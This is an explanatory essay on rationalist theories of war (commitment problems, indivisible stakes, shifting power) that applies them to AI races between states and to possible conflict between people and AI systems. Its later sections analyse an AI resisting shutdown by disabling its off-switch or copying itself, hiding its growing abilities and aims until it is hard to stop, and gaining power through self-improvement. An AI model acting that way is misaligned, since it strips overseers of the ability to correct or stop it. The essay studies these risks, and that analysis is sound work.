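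Parties sometimes bargain over things that are themselves sources of power. Before the Winter War of 1939, the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The islands were worth much less than a war, but the Finns refused because they expected Stalin to use the advantage to press for more, as he had just done in the Baltic states. Fearon thinks that Stalin's inability to commit to demanding nothing more may have contributed to a war that neither side wanted, though he adds that private information also hindered the talks.

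Suppose A holds 0.3 of a territory and B holds 0.7. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and war would destroy 0.2 of the territory's value. Fighting is then worth 0.4 to each side, so A will fight unless it gets more land. But the next piece of land includes a mountain pass that would raise A's chance of winning to 80%. Once A held the pass, it could expect 0.64 by fighting, and B could keep at most 0.36. A patient B would do better to fight now for 0.4. Both would prefer a permanent even split to war, but A would not accept half once it had the pass. If the pass raised A's chance only to 70%, B could keep as much as 0.44 and would hand over the pass.

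Fearon later showed that land can bring power without causing this problem, even though each concession weakens B and invites another demand. If each small piece of land adds only a little to A's chance of winning, A makes a series of small demands, each of which leaves B as well off conceding as fighting. B keeps losing land, but the two sides never go to war. War occurs only if some piece of land causes a sudden jump in A's power.

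Powell shows that how large the jump must be to cause war depends on who makes the offers. If A, which is gaining the land, makes all the offers, it takes everything the two sides save by keeping the peace. B then gets nothing to make up for its loss of power, and if it is patient enough, it will fight over a jump of any size. If B makes the offers, it keeps the savings, and the jump must be more than d / (1 − d), the same 0.25 as before.

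This kind of dispute can look like one over an indivisible stake, because B refuses to give up even a small piece. Powell argues that disputes over truly indivisible stakes are also commitment problems.

Power can also shift within one of the parties. Suppose state A has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the stakes. The state as a whole would accept any share above 0.48, and its opponent would concede up to 0.68, so they should be able to settle. But A has two factions, and whichever is in power must give 20% of what the state has to the other. The ruling faction has a 50% chance of staying in power if A settles and a 90% chance if A wins a war. It therefore refuses any share below 0.71, which is more than the opponent would concede, and the two states fight. The other faction would like to prevent the war by promising its rivals a larger share, but it could break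 the promise as soon as it took power.

### When keeping the peace costs more than war

In all these examples, war consumes resources but keeping the peace does not. Powell also considers a case in which both sides have to spend resources on forces that deter an attack, and war can then occur without any shift in power.

Suppose A and B each have half of the resources and must spend 0.15 of the total on arms in every round to deter the other from attacking. Each has 0.35 left. If one side eliminated the other, it would no longer need to arm and could keep everything the war had not destroyed. With even odds and a fifth of the resources destroyed, war gives each side an expected 0.4 in each later round, so patient parties would rather fight than keep arming. Each could have 0.5 if both disarmed, but neither could trust the other to stay disarmed.

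If the two sides are patient and their combined military spending takes a larger share of their resources than war would destroy, at least one of them prefers war. In this example, military spending takes 0.3 of their resources and war would destroy 0.2. If a side can also improve its odds of winning by rearming and attacking, even lower military spending can lead to war.

President Eisenhower seriously considered this argument in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He wrote to his secretary of state that the United States could deter an attack, but that the cost of doing so indefinitely might drive it to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he thought, the government would have to consider whether it had a duty to start a war at the best available moment. The United States went on paying for deterrence for decades and did not attack.

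### How such a war could end

Fighting can reveal private information, but it is harder to see how it could solve a commitment problem. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) argue that the theory is incomplete unless it explains this. In most of the models above, war ends the commitment problem by eliminating one side, but most real wars end in a compromise. If the sides can make peace while the problem remains, it is unclear how it could have caused the war.

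Their own model treats war as a series of battles, and the two sides can redivide whatever is left before each one. A side that attacks while the other is not fighting runs no risk of collapse in that battle, though the prospect of a long, expensive war could still deter it. But both sides want to settle as soon as they can, so the victim cannot credibly threaten to fight for long, and a surprise attack becomes tempting. War in this model therefore requires both a large, rapid shift in power and the lack of a credible threat of a long war.

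Fighting makes a settlement easier to keep by destroying resources. As the two sides have less left to win from each other, attacking again becomes less attractive, and at some point both will keep a settlement. By then, the losses from the war may exceed the value of the original prize. If the prize is large enough compared with the losses from each battle, the two sides never reach that point and fight until one collapses.

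This is a good answer for wars that begin with a surprise attack. It applies less clearly to a rising power, because a side whose economy is growing faster will keep growing after a truce. Fighting would have to damage the source of that growth, or the declining side would soon face the same choice again.

### Experiments with people

Historians can rarely measure how much leaders care about the future, so it is hard to test from the historical record whether patience makes preventive war more likely. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) tested this in a laboratory using Fearon's model. In each round, pairs of students divided a prize worth one point. The student in A's position made an offer. If the student in B's position refused it, a lottery gave one of them the whole prize for the rest of the game, and each lost 0.2 points. A's chance of winning the lottery was 30% in the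 first round and 70% after that.

The two groups of 36 students differed only in the chance that the game would continue after each round, which was 70% in the first group and 30% in the second. This chance served as the discount factor. In the first group, the model predicts that B will refuse any first offer, because fighting at once is worth about 2.1 points to B, while even the entire first prize, followed by poor offers later, is worth about 1.6. In the second group, the model predicts that A will offer 0.73 and B will accept. Each student played every other student in the session once, then repeated all the pairings, to give them time to learn.

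On the second run, students refused 63% of first offers when the game was likely to continue and 51% when it was not. This difference is in the predicted direction but statistically weak (p = 0.08). It is also hard to interpret, because offers averaged only 0.63 when the game was not likely to continue, and B was right to refuse offers that low. Among offers of 0.7 or more, students refused 61% when the game was likely to continue and 35% when it was not (p < 0.01).

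Tingley's results support the claim that a longer future can make fighting more likely, but they don't match the model's exact predictions. Under the model, students in the first group should have refused every offer, but they accepted more than a third. The gap between the groups was larger on the second run than on the first, which suggests that people needed practice to see the commitment problem. Tingley also ran the game with students in a game theory course, some before and some after a lecture on repeated games. Those who played after the lecture were 9 percentage points more likely to refuse, but the margin of error runs from 5 points less likely to 25 points more likely.

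*Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2017) used laboratory experiments to separate the effects of private information and the commitment problem. The commitment problem made conflict much more common. When power was shifting, conflict was about as common with private information as without it. If a coming shift already gives the declining side a reason to fight, uncertainty about its opponent may add little. Private information could still cause conflict when power is stable.

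## Stakes that cannot be divided

In the disputes described so far, the two sides could split the prize in almost any proportion. A throne cannot be split this way, and neither can the baby in the story of King Solomon's judgment. If a dispute has only a few possible settlements, they may all fall outside the bargaining range. War could then seem rational even if both sides knew the odds and always kept their promises.

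Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a war over a throne, and the war would destroy a fifth of the throne's value. War is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. Both would prefer any split that gave A between 48% and 68% of the value to war, but the throne can only go entirely to A or entirely to B, and whichever side got nothing would rather fight.

The danger of war is greatest when both sides have a fair chance of winning. If B had only a 10% chance and war brought it a fixed loss of 0.15, B would expect to lose more than it gained by fighting, so it would let A have the throne.

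### Payments, turns and draws

In *Dividing the Indivisible*, Young observes that people can divide almost everything, so "indivisible" usually means difficult or costly to divide. Fearon discounts indivisible stakes as a cause of war because the two sides can use payments or lotteries instead, and he gives examples of both. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war, though the two countries went to war that year anyway. In the example of the throne, A could take the throne and pay B between 0.32 and 0.52 of its value, and both would do better than by fighting. If neither side can pay, they can draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to share out construction contracts without a war.

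Leaders often fail to use these methods. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon doubts that anyone thought of having the candidates alternate as king, which would have broken too many conventions to be workable at home. Nationalism also made it harder for leaders in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to trade land as earlier rulers had done. Fearon concludes that many stakes may be indivisible in practice, but usually because of domestic politics rather than the stakes themselves.

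### The costless lottery

Powell makes a stronger objection, which holds even if the throne is truly indivisible and neither side has anything else to offer. War works like a lottery for the throne, with a 60% chance for A and a 40% chance for B, except that it destroys a fifth of the throne's value. The two sides could instead hold a draw with the same odds and destroy nothing, which would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, compared with 0.48 and 0.32 from war. A bargaining range therefore exists, but the sides bargain over the odds of the draw instead of shares of the throne.

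Whoever loses the draw holds nothing but can still expect a payoff from fighting, 0.32 for B or 0.48 for A. Each side would like to promise beforehand to respect the result, but neither has a reason to keep the promise once it has lost. Powell compares this to a contract dispute between two companies. Both would rather go to arbitration than pay for a trial if their chances of winning are about the same either way, but arbitration is of little use if the loser can still go to court. He therefore counts indivisible stakes as a commitment problem, which leaves two rationalist causes of war instead of three.

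*TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, describes a proposal, similar to Powell's lottery, that nations settle who would win a war by having their drones fight each other without killing anyone. This would be much better than war if the fighting stopped there. But a nation whose drones had lost would still have its other weapons, and might prefer a real war to accepting the result.

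Regular payments can be easier to enforce than the result of drawing lots, because both sides get something. Suppose the throne yields 1 each round and A, who holds it, pays B 0.4 of that. If A stops paying, B will fight, and A's average income will fall from 0.6 a round to 0.48. If B attacks, its average income will fall from 0.4 to 0.32. Both therefore have a reason to continue, provided they are patient and the balance of power stays the same. A single payment at the start would not work as well, because B could take the money and then fight. Taking turns on the throne can also work, unless holding it makes A strong enough to refuse to step down.

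Powell's argument also assumes that both sides agree on the odds. If each side were certain of winning, no lottery would satisfy both, just as no split of the $100 would.

### Parties that like risk

The same reasoning applies to the gamblers in the earlier example, who valued a share at its square and each insisted on about $55 of the $100. They could toss a coin for the whole sum, which would be worth 0.5 to each, compared with 0.3 from a war with even odds and a cost of 0.2. Powell credits Fearon with pointing out that the argument extends to states that like risk.

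The loser of the toss would still prefer war to having nothing, and here the winner could not prevent war with a payment. The loser would want about $55 not to fight, leaving the winner with $45. A gambler values $45 at only about 0.2, so the winner would rather fight too. Parties that like risk therefore depend more on a binding draw than cautious parties do, even if the prize is as easy to divide as money.

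### Holy places and disputed homelands

Scholars who study conflicts over sacred land give indivisibility a larger role. Hassner (2003), in *To Halve and to Hold*, argues that sacred sites are indivisible in a way that other land is not, because of how believers experience the sacred. Goddard (2006), in *Uncommon Ground*, argues instead that territory can become indivisible during negotiations. Politicians justify their claims in ways that will win them support, but some justifications leave them unable to accept any claim from the other side as legitimate. The two sides then make incompatible demands, and the territory becomes indivisible without anyone intending it. Goddard argues that this happened in Ulster, as rival politicians competed for support in the dispute over Ireland's right to self-rule.

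Negotiators who can make territory indivisible may also be able to make it divisible again, but the political scientist Monica Toft doubts that it is so simple. Sosis reports in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* that she argues indivisibility created by people can cause as much trouble as the natural kind unless it is easy to change.

Sosis accepts that holy buildings and objects are generally indivisible, but he is more hopeful about land. He thinks believers need their idea of a sacred land to remain whole, but that this idea may be very different from the physical territory. From 1972, Israeli governments described Gaza as eternally united with Israel, yet Israel handed governance of Gaza to the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993 and removed the Israeli settlements in 2005. Compromise is sometimes possible even at holy sites. In *War on Sacred Grounds*, Hassner describes successful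 compromises in Jerusalem in 1967 and in Mecca in 1979.

Goddard's work is a good reason not to assume that the possible settlements are fixed before talks begin. It does not refute Powell, whose argument grants that the stake is indivisible and does not depend on how it became so. Two sides whose own arguments had led them to incompatible claims to a territory could still draw lots for it.

But believers might object to the draw itself. Breger (2021), writing about Jerusalem, says many people on both sides think control of a place is worth nothing unless it is absolute. Someone who feels this way might be able to bear losing a holy site in battle but not gambling it away. Suppose taking part in a draw felt like a betrayal, which lowered the draw's value by 0.15 for each side. The draw would then be worth 0.45 to A and 0.25 to B, and both would prefer war. Neither different odds nor a way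 to enforce the result would help, because the two sides would lose 0.3 in total from the draw and only 0.2 from war.

Powell's claim that a bargaining range always exists therefore depends on the parties caring only about who gets the prize and what the war destroys. If they also care about how they settle the dispute, an indivisible stake can cause war without any commitment problem. *On the Resolution of Conflicts Over Sacred Goods* (Eswaran and Neary 2018) models one possible remedy, in which negotiation becomes possible after each side, at some loss to itself, makes a symbolic gesture acknowledging what the other holds sacred. In the example, a gesture that reduced the sense of betrayal to 0.05 would make the draw better than war for both sides again, as long as they lost little by making it.

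### Control of a decisive technology

*Conflict*, from the textbook AI Safety Book, lists indivisible stakes among the factors that might lead AI agents to fight each other or people instead of negotiating. A likely example seems to be sole control of a technology that would let its owner dominate everyone else. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on rivalry between states, sets this cause aside, partly because the rivals could draw lots for the stake.

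Two states could draw lots for the right to build a decisive AI system, with the loser agreeing to stop its own work, but they would have difficulty enforcing the result. The loser could still attack or build a system in secret before the winner finished. After that, the winner could take whatever it liked, including things that were never part of the draw. The loser would therefore have more reason to fight than the loser of a draw for a throne, and would have to act before the winner's system was complete. The winner could promise a share of the benefits, but the loser would have no way to enforce the promise.

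The two states might do better to own one system together. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) calls for research on AI systems suited to joint ownership. It warns that nations which cannot agree on what a shared system should do may build separate ones, in a race that leaves each less time to make its own safe. Joint ownership would divide the system's effort instead of the system itself, for example with 60% going to A's aims and 40% to B's. A and B would still have to agree on the terms, and *TASRA* notes that a fair plan may fail because one party doesn't find it attractive enough to keep negotiating. A and B would also need to prevent each other from seizing the system. Code that both could read might help to enforce the shares, or to hold the loser of a draw to the result.

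### The off-switch

People and an AI system might come into conflict over whether people can turn the system off. *The shutdown problem* explains that many goals would give a system a reason to prevent its shutdown, because it could achieve more of what it wants by staying on. The off-switch looks indivisible because it either works or it doesn't.

A lottery over the off switch would settle little. If the AI system won the right to have the switch removed, people could still turn the system off before anyone removed the switch. If people won, the system could still try to disable the switch or copy itself elsewhere.

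A payment might work better. People could devote some resources to the system's goals as long as it left the switch alone. Both sides would gain from this arrangement if each expected to do worse in a conflict. But a system that had been turned off could not make people continue the payments. People would also have little protection if the system broke the agreement, because disabling the switch would shift power towards the system.

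The right to use the switch is easier to divide than the switch itself. People could agree to use it only in stated circumstances, to require the consent of several keyholders, or to give it up after a trial period. Each agreement would partly serve the system's goals, but people with a working switch could ignore the terms, so the system would need some reason to trust them.

### Goals that are met wholly or not at all

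A stake can also be easy to divide even when its value to one side is not. In *Visibility and Indivisibility*, Fennell (2021) gives the example of a species that needs a minimum population to survive. Similarly, an AI system might need a certain amount of computing power to complete a task and have no use for less.

Goals that require only a certain share of a resource sometimes make peace easier. If A needs 40% of the computing power and B needs 50%, both can have all they want, and neither can gain from war. A threshold can also protect a weaker party. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) describes a case in which an AI system gains nothing by giving people less than a certain share, so any deal it chooses gives them at least that much.

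War can break out when the two sides' needs are incompatible. Suppose A needs at least 70% of the computing power, while B values every part of it equally. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, which would destroy a fifth of the computing power. The remaining 80% would still be enough for A, so war is worth 0.6 to it. War is worth 0.32 to B, as before. If A takes the 70% or more that it needs, B gets at most 0.3 and would rather fight. If A takes less, it gets nothing of value and would rather fight too.

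A lottery could make both better off. If A had an 80% chance of getting its 70% and otherwise got nothing, the lottery would be worth 0.8 to A and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44 to B. But whichever side lost the lottery would again do better by fighting.

A regular payment would be easier to enforce. B needs only slightly more than 0.02 on top of its 0.3 to prefer peace, and if A cares only about completing its task, it loses nothing it values by handing over its other possessions. If A paid B 0.1 in every round, A would lose by stopping the payments and B would lose by attacking. This depends on A having something else that B wants, and on the extra computing power not making A much more likely to win a war. If it did, B would have the same reason to refuse as the Finns had when Stalin asked for their islands.

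## Rapid AI progress as a cause of preventive war

AI could shift power between states as suddenly as in the example of preventive war, where A's chance of winning rose from 30% to 70% in a single round. If a state's AI systems took over the work of AI research, each improvement could speed up the next, and a lead of a few months could become enormous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a lead large enough to achieve "complete world domination" a decisive strategic advantage. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list preventive war among the catastrophes that a race for this advantage could cause. They think such a war is especially plausible if the leader cannot credibly promise not to dominate its rivals.

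### A lead that could become decisive

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, examines a case where the United States is ahead in developing artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field, and China fears what will follow. China might be content with an American superintelligence if it could be sure the United States would leave it alone. But the penalties that states face today for breaking a treaty, such as the loss of trade and allies, would mean little to a state that dominated everyone else. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it afterwards.

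He considers one possible exception, in which the United States instructs its AI systems never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any attempt to build a replacement without the same rule. He suspects that the United States would be reluctant to restrict itself this much.

Under Powell's condition, China might have no reason to attack a rival that AI would soon make certain to win a war, as long as China could still do as much damage. Suppose A and B have even odds of winning, with the same prizes and discount factor of 0.9 as before, but war would now be nuclear and would destroy 60% of everything. B could expect 2 from fighting now, out of a total of 10. If AI then made A certain to win, but B could still do as much damage, A could expect 4 from a war in the next round. B could keep the other 6 in peace. With this round's prize included and the 6 discounted, peace would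 be worth up to 6.4 to B, so B would not attack.

Now suppose that AI also let A disarm B, so that a later war would destroy nothing. A could then demand everything from the next round on. The most B could get from peace would be the whole of the current prize, worth 1, so B would do better to attack now, which is worth 2. The danger of preventive war therefore depends more on whether the loser could still hurt the winner than on who would win. Delaney draws a similar distinction between a decisive advantage, which makes a state almost sure to get its way, and an overwhelming one, which lets it do so while losing almost nothing.

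Fearon doubts that AI will remove the loser's ability to retaliate. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), he argues that no attacker could be confident of destroying all the nuclear weapons of a well-prepared state. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and buried stores at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities, where no missile defence would stop them.

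Fearon also expects delays between an idea and a working weapon. Even if an AI system produced a brilliant design for a swarm of drones, people would still have to build factories, train forces and settle thousands of disputes about how to use it. Such delays would make preventive war less likely by spreading the rise in power over several rounds.

This argument gives strong reason to doubt that nuclear deterrence will be lost suddenly and completely, but less reason to doubt smaller changes. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike against today's forces more likely to succeed, and that efforts to restore deterrence could themselves be dangerous. Leaders may also be wrong about what AI can do. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that stability depends on what decision-makers believe. A leader who wrongly believes that a rival will soon be able to disarm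 his country has as much reason to attack as one who is right.

### Threatening sabotage

A state that fears a rival's AI project could stop it without starting a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If any state made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start covertly, move on to open cyberattacks, and physically attack data centres as a last resort. Because each state would know this, none would make the bid.

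Sabotage can be worth attempting even for a state that would never choose war. Suppose B's payoff would be 1 if it were dominated, 5 under an even balance and 0.5 after a nuclear war. B would rather submit than start a war. But it gains 4 if sabotage preserves the balance and loses 0.5 if sabotage leads to war, so it should try unless war is more than eight times as likely as success. If B instead thinks a nuclear war would be much worse than losing everything in dispute, and would leave it 20 worse off than submission, success would have to be more than five times as likely as war.

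Delaney puts rough probabilities on the main steps. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States reaches superintelligence alone. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If China attacks, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Together, these figures imply a chance of about 25% that sabotage or the threat of it holds back American AI, and a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one analyst's judgements, but they suggest that anyone who hopes American AI will be held back this way should take seriously the risk that the United States will not back down.

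*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an earlier article by Wildeford and Delaney, objects that nuclear deterrence depends on an unmistakable event, the launch of a weapon, and that AI progress has no such event. A leader could advance in steps each too small to justify an attack, and its rival might not know when to act until it was too late. In a comment on the article, a defender of the proposal suggested that a state would cross a clearer line if it set thousands of AI systems to do AI research without people. This would probably take months to produce results, and rivals could notice and disrupt it. Delaney adds that a rival could show where its limits lay by starting with small attacks.

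The threatened attack must also be able to stop the project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* compares the proposal with a 2023 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted states to ban frontier AI development and enforce the ban by air strike if necessary. That plan assumed that other states could detect and interrupt some level of AI progress in time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that sabotage could do more than delay AI, because better algorithms and chips do not depend on any one data centre. As these improve, developers may no longer need the large data centres that are easiest to attack. Developers might also learn to protect their projects so well against hackers and saboteurs that rivals could threaten them only with missiles.

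A threat to launch missiles at American soil would be much less believable than a threat of cyberattack, though even a cyberattack could be risky. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might also prefer to steal the leading model or copy it quickly. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to resort to sabotage, because it has no other way to compete.

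The most likely benefit of sabotage is therefore a delay, which helps only if the rivals use the time to reach an agreement they can enforce. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI ecosystem, to make conflict less attractive. Greater resilience would give a rival less to gain from sabotage, but a rival that still expected to be dominated would have to choose between submission and war. It would therefore also need some assurance that it could survive losing the race.

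### Visible and hidden investments

Powell's condition takes the rise in A's power as given, but a state chooses whether to arm and can take its rival's reaction into account. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro showed in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that if a rival can clearly see a state investing in arms, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace prevails. If the rival cannot see it, the state may be tempted to arm in secret, and the rival may attack without good evidence that the state has armed.

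Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 30% to 70% only if A builds a new weapon. If A doesn't build it, A and B go on dividing each prize 0.34 to 0.66, which is worth 3.4 to A and 6.6 to B. If B sees A start building it, B attacks as before, and the war is worth 2.4 to A and 5.6 to B. A therefore doesn't build the weapon, and there is no war.

If A could build the weapon in secret and B did not attack, A would get 0.34 in the current round and 0.56 in every later round, or 5.38 in all, and B would get 4.62. B knows that A is tempted, and it does better by attacking once it thinks the chance that A is building the weapon is slightly more than 50%. So B may attack even if A has built nothing. Debs and Monteiro use this reasoning to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

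Such mistakes are more likely when the attacker loses less by attacking. If attacking were worth 6.2 to B instead of 5.6, B would attack at a suspicion of only 20%. Debs and Monteiro likewise found that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against opponents that are not arming. This is a problem for deterrence by sabotage, which is attractive because the attacker loses less than in a war. For the same reason, a state may resort to sabotage on weak evidence.

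Rivals can find a large data centre, but they cannot easily tell from outside what AI projects run there. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state may miss an advance that will let its rival dominate, or may mistake normal activity for a threat and attack unnecessarily. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Fearon's chapter, explain that inspections are hard to agree on because military and civilian AI often work in the same way. A state would have to expose many of its economic and military secrets to show that it was not preparing for dominance.

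Secrecy also makes it harder to steal from a developer or sabotage its work. Delaney suggests that supporters of deterrence might forgo the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals could see enough to know whether to worry. But a rival that can see into a project may also be able to steal from it. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the main danger, and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed leads companies and states to neglect safety. Debs and Monteiro's result supports Kreps on openness but not on speed, because rivals can more easily deter a visible investment if they have time to react.

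### Measured progress and the chance of winning

A common measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for cyber tasks at an 80% success rate. Over a year, the 4.2-month rate means a sevenfold increase and the 89-day rate a seventeenfold increase. METR (May 2026) warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level the strongest models had already reached.

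None of these figures measures p. If the length of task that a state's AI systems can complete doubles, its chance of winning a war might rise from 50% to 51% or from 50% to 90%. The size of the increase depends on which tasks matter in war, how many systems the state can run, what weapons they control, and how the other side responds. An opponent would also look for problems the systems handle badly, which a test with a fixed set of problems doesn't do. Test results could also improve steadily while p changed suddenly, for example if the systems became able to find submarines.

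To apply the condition on shifting power, one needs to know p, one side's probability of winning a war, both now and in the next round. Nobody can read either value from a benchmark, so the measured pace of AI progress is a reason to take a large shift in power seriously, but it does not show that one is coming. If both sides' AI systems improve at the same rate, p may not change.

### Why people and AI systems might fight

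Goldstein considers war between people and AI systems themselves. The systems he has in mind have goals that conflict with ours, can reason about what an opponent will do, and are roughly as powerful as humans. Much weaker systems would not threaten people, and much stronger ones would have little reason to bargain with them. The systems could fight a civil or guerrilla war without a government of their own.

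He uses the version of the model in which war destroys a fraction d of the stakes. His text gives the possible settlements as running from p(1 − d) to (1 − p)(1 − d), but the second figure is the least that B will accept, not the most that B will let A have. A's share should run from

p(1 − d) to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

If p is 0.6 and d is 0.2, the corrected range is 0.48 to 0.68, whereas Goldstein's formula puts the upper end at 0.32, below the lower end. The corrected range always has width d. The error does not affect his argument about why the two sides might fail to settle inside the range.

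His first premise is that people will find it hard to estimate an AI system's chance of winning a war. Benchmarks do not measure it, and no such war has happened. The fighting might be over information and networks instead of territory, and biological weapons would not harm a machine. People also understand little about how AI systems make decisions, and systems that behave predictably in tests can behave differently elsewhere.

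But if an outcome is equally hard for both sides to predict, they could still agree on rough odds. Goldstein's second premise is that they won't, because people and AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently. He also expects many people to be overconfident because they see AI systems as tools that could never fight back. Both sides would also have reason to bluff, and bluffs work better when nobody can check them.

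No settlement satisfies both sides if A's estimate of its own chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of A's chance by more than d / (1 − d), where d is the share of the stakes that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, this threshold is 25 percentage points. For example, people who were certain of winning would demand at least 80% of the stakes, and an AI system that put its own chance at 30% would demand at least 24%, for a total of 104%. If war would destroy half of the stakes or more, some settlement would satisfy both sides however much they disagreed about the odds.

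An open disagreement about the odds of winning is best explained by the two sides forming beliefs in different ways, because Fey and Ramsay's theorem applies only to parties that start from common beliefs. Still, today's AI systems learn largely from human writing, so their starting beliefs may be closer to ours than Goldstein suggests. Uncertainty about how much an AI system would concede can arise even when both sides agree on the odds, and it seems more likely to lead to war.

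### Growing power and the bargains that increase it

The third premise is that AI systems will become more powerful, perhaps suddenly. Goldstein gives three reasons. Models improve predictably as developers train them with more data and computing power. Some abilities seem to appear abruptly as models grow. AI systems that improve AI systems could also accelerate progress. Abrupt gains matter most for preventive war, but Delaney considers a large unexpected jump unlikely because progress has been so steady.

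People would be the declining side, and at first they could stop an AI system with very little loss. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of winning a conflict today, and stopping it would destroy only 1% of the stakes. With a discount factor of 0.9, people would prefer to act now if the system's chance of winning would rise to 7% in the next round. A system that understood this would have a strong reason to hide its growing abilities and its aims until it was harder to stop. It would be like the state that arms in secret. People might then shut down a harmless system because they could not tell it apart from a dangerous one.

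AI progress differs from the rise of a rival state because people decide how much computing power and training an AI system gets, so they could slow its growth without attacking it. They may fail to slow it if developers are competing, or if the system can already improve itself.

Goldstein's fourth premise concerns bargains that themselves change the balance of power. An AI system becomes stronger if people let it improve itself and weaker if it accepts an off-switch. He thinks there is no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because allowing even a little of it lets the system gain some power.

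A small shift in power need not cause a war if the declining side keeps the benefits of avoiding war. People could allow limited improvements and then bargain again. The danger comes from improvements whose effects nobody can limit in advance. For example, a small improvement in a system's ability to do AI research might quickly lead to a much larger one.

### Missing limits on war

Goldstein's last premise is about how the two sides would fight a war. Each side can wage total war or observe limits. If both observe limits, each gets 0.4, and if both wage total war, each gets 0.1. If only one wages total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by observing limits if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so.

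The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies coordinate on such limits through focal points, which are lines that both sides recognise without discussing them. Examples include a shoreline and the distinction between nuclear and other weapons. Focal points work best when they apply to both sides. But AI systems may have no civilians or cities for us to spare in return for them sparing ours, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. Copying the other side's actions often sustains cooperation, but this is also harder if the attacker has nothing that corresponds to what it attacked.

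Goldstein calls this a commitment problem, but in his example either side would do worse by breaking an agreement to observe limits, getting 0.3 instead of 0.4. The two sides face a coordination problem, which talking could help them solve. A promise might not be fully convincing, since even a side that planned total war would want the other to hold back. But people and AI systems could at least create focal points by agreeing on them in advance.

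The lack of limits might even make war less likely to start. If both sides expected total war, they would expect more destruction, which would widen the bargaining range. But any war that did start would be much worse, so the lack of limits adds more to the harm of the war Goldstein fears than to its probability.

### Who could enforce the remedies

Goldstein proposes better tests of AI capabilities, especially those that matter in war, and more research into how AI systems work. People can do both without the AI systems' consent, and the results would help the two sides agree on the current odds of winning a war. But the results would not solve the commitment problem. If an accurate test showed that a system was about to become much stronger, people would have more reason to act immediately than when they were unsure.

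A cap on AI capabilities would deal with the shift in power directly. It would have to limit something measurable, such as computing power, and people could only guess how that related to p. People can enforce the cap on a system while they control its training, but they would also have to enforce it on each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the risks of a race and the benefits of cooperation should make each state prefer that nobody races, even over racing alone. If they are right, states mainly need a way to verify that the others are keeping to the cap. If a state would rather race alone, the others must also be able to punish it for breaking the cap.

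Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems a place in democratic institutions, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own. He relies on the finding that democracies almost never fight each other. That evidence comes from human states, and it is unclear how voting would work for a system that can make a thousand copies of itself. A separate AI state could agree to a border and punish its own members for crossing it. But it would also help AI systems act together against people. Goldstein elsewhere wants to prevent this by building systems that think in very different ways.

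He also proposes letting AI systems own property and make contracts, an idea he developed with Peter Salib in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). If people and AI systems traded, both would lose more by fighting, so it would take a larger shift in power to give people a reason to act first. In the example of the system with a 5% chance of winning, suppose trade became so valuable that stopping the system would destroy 20% of the stakes instead of 1%. Its chance of winning would then have to rise above 33%, instead of about 7%, for people to prefer stopping it.

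Contract rights also depend on the courts. A court could make a company pay an AI system what it owed, because the company is weaker than the state, but it could not stop people as a whole from abolishing AI systems' rights, or compel an AI system that had become stronger than the state. These rights are most secure while neither side could easily do without the other, and that balance of power may not last long.

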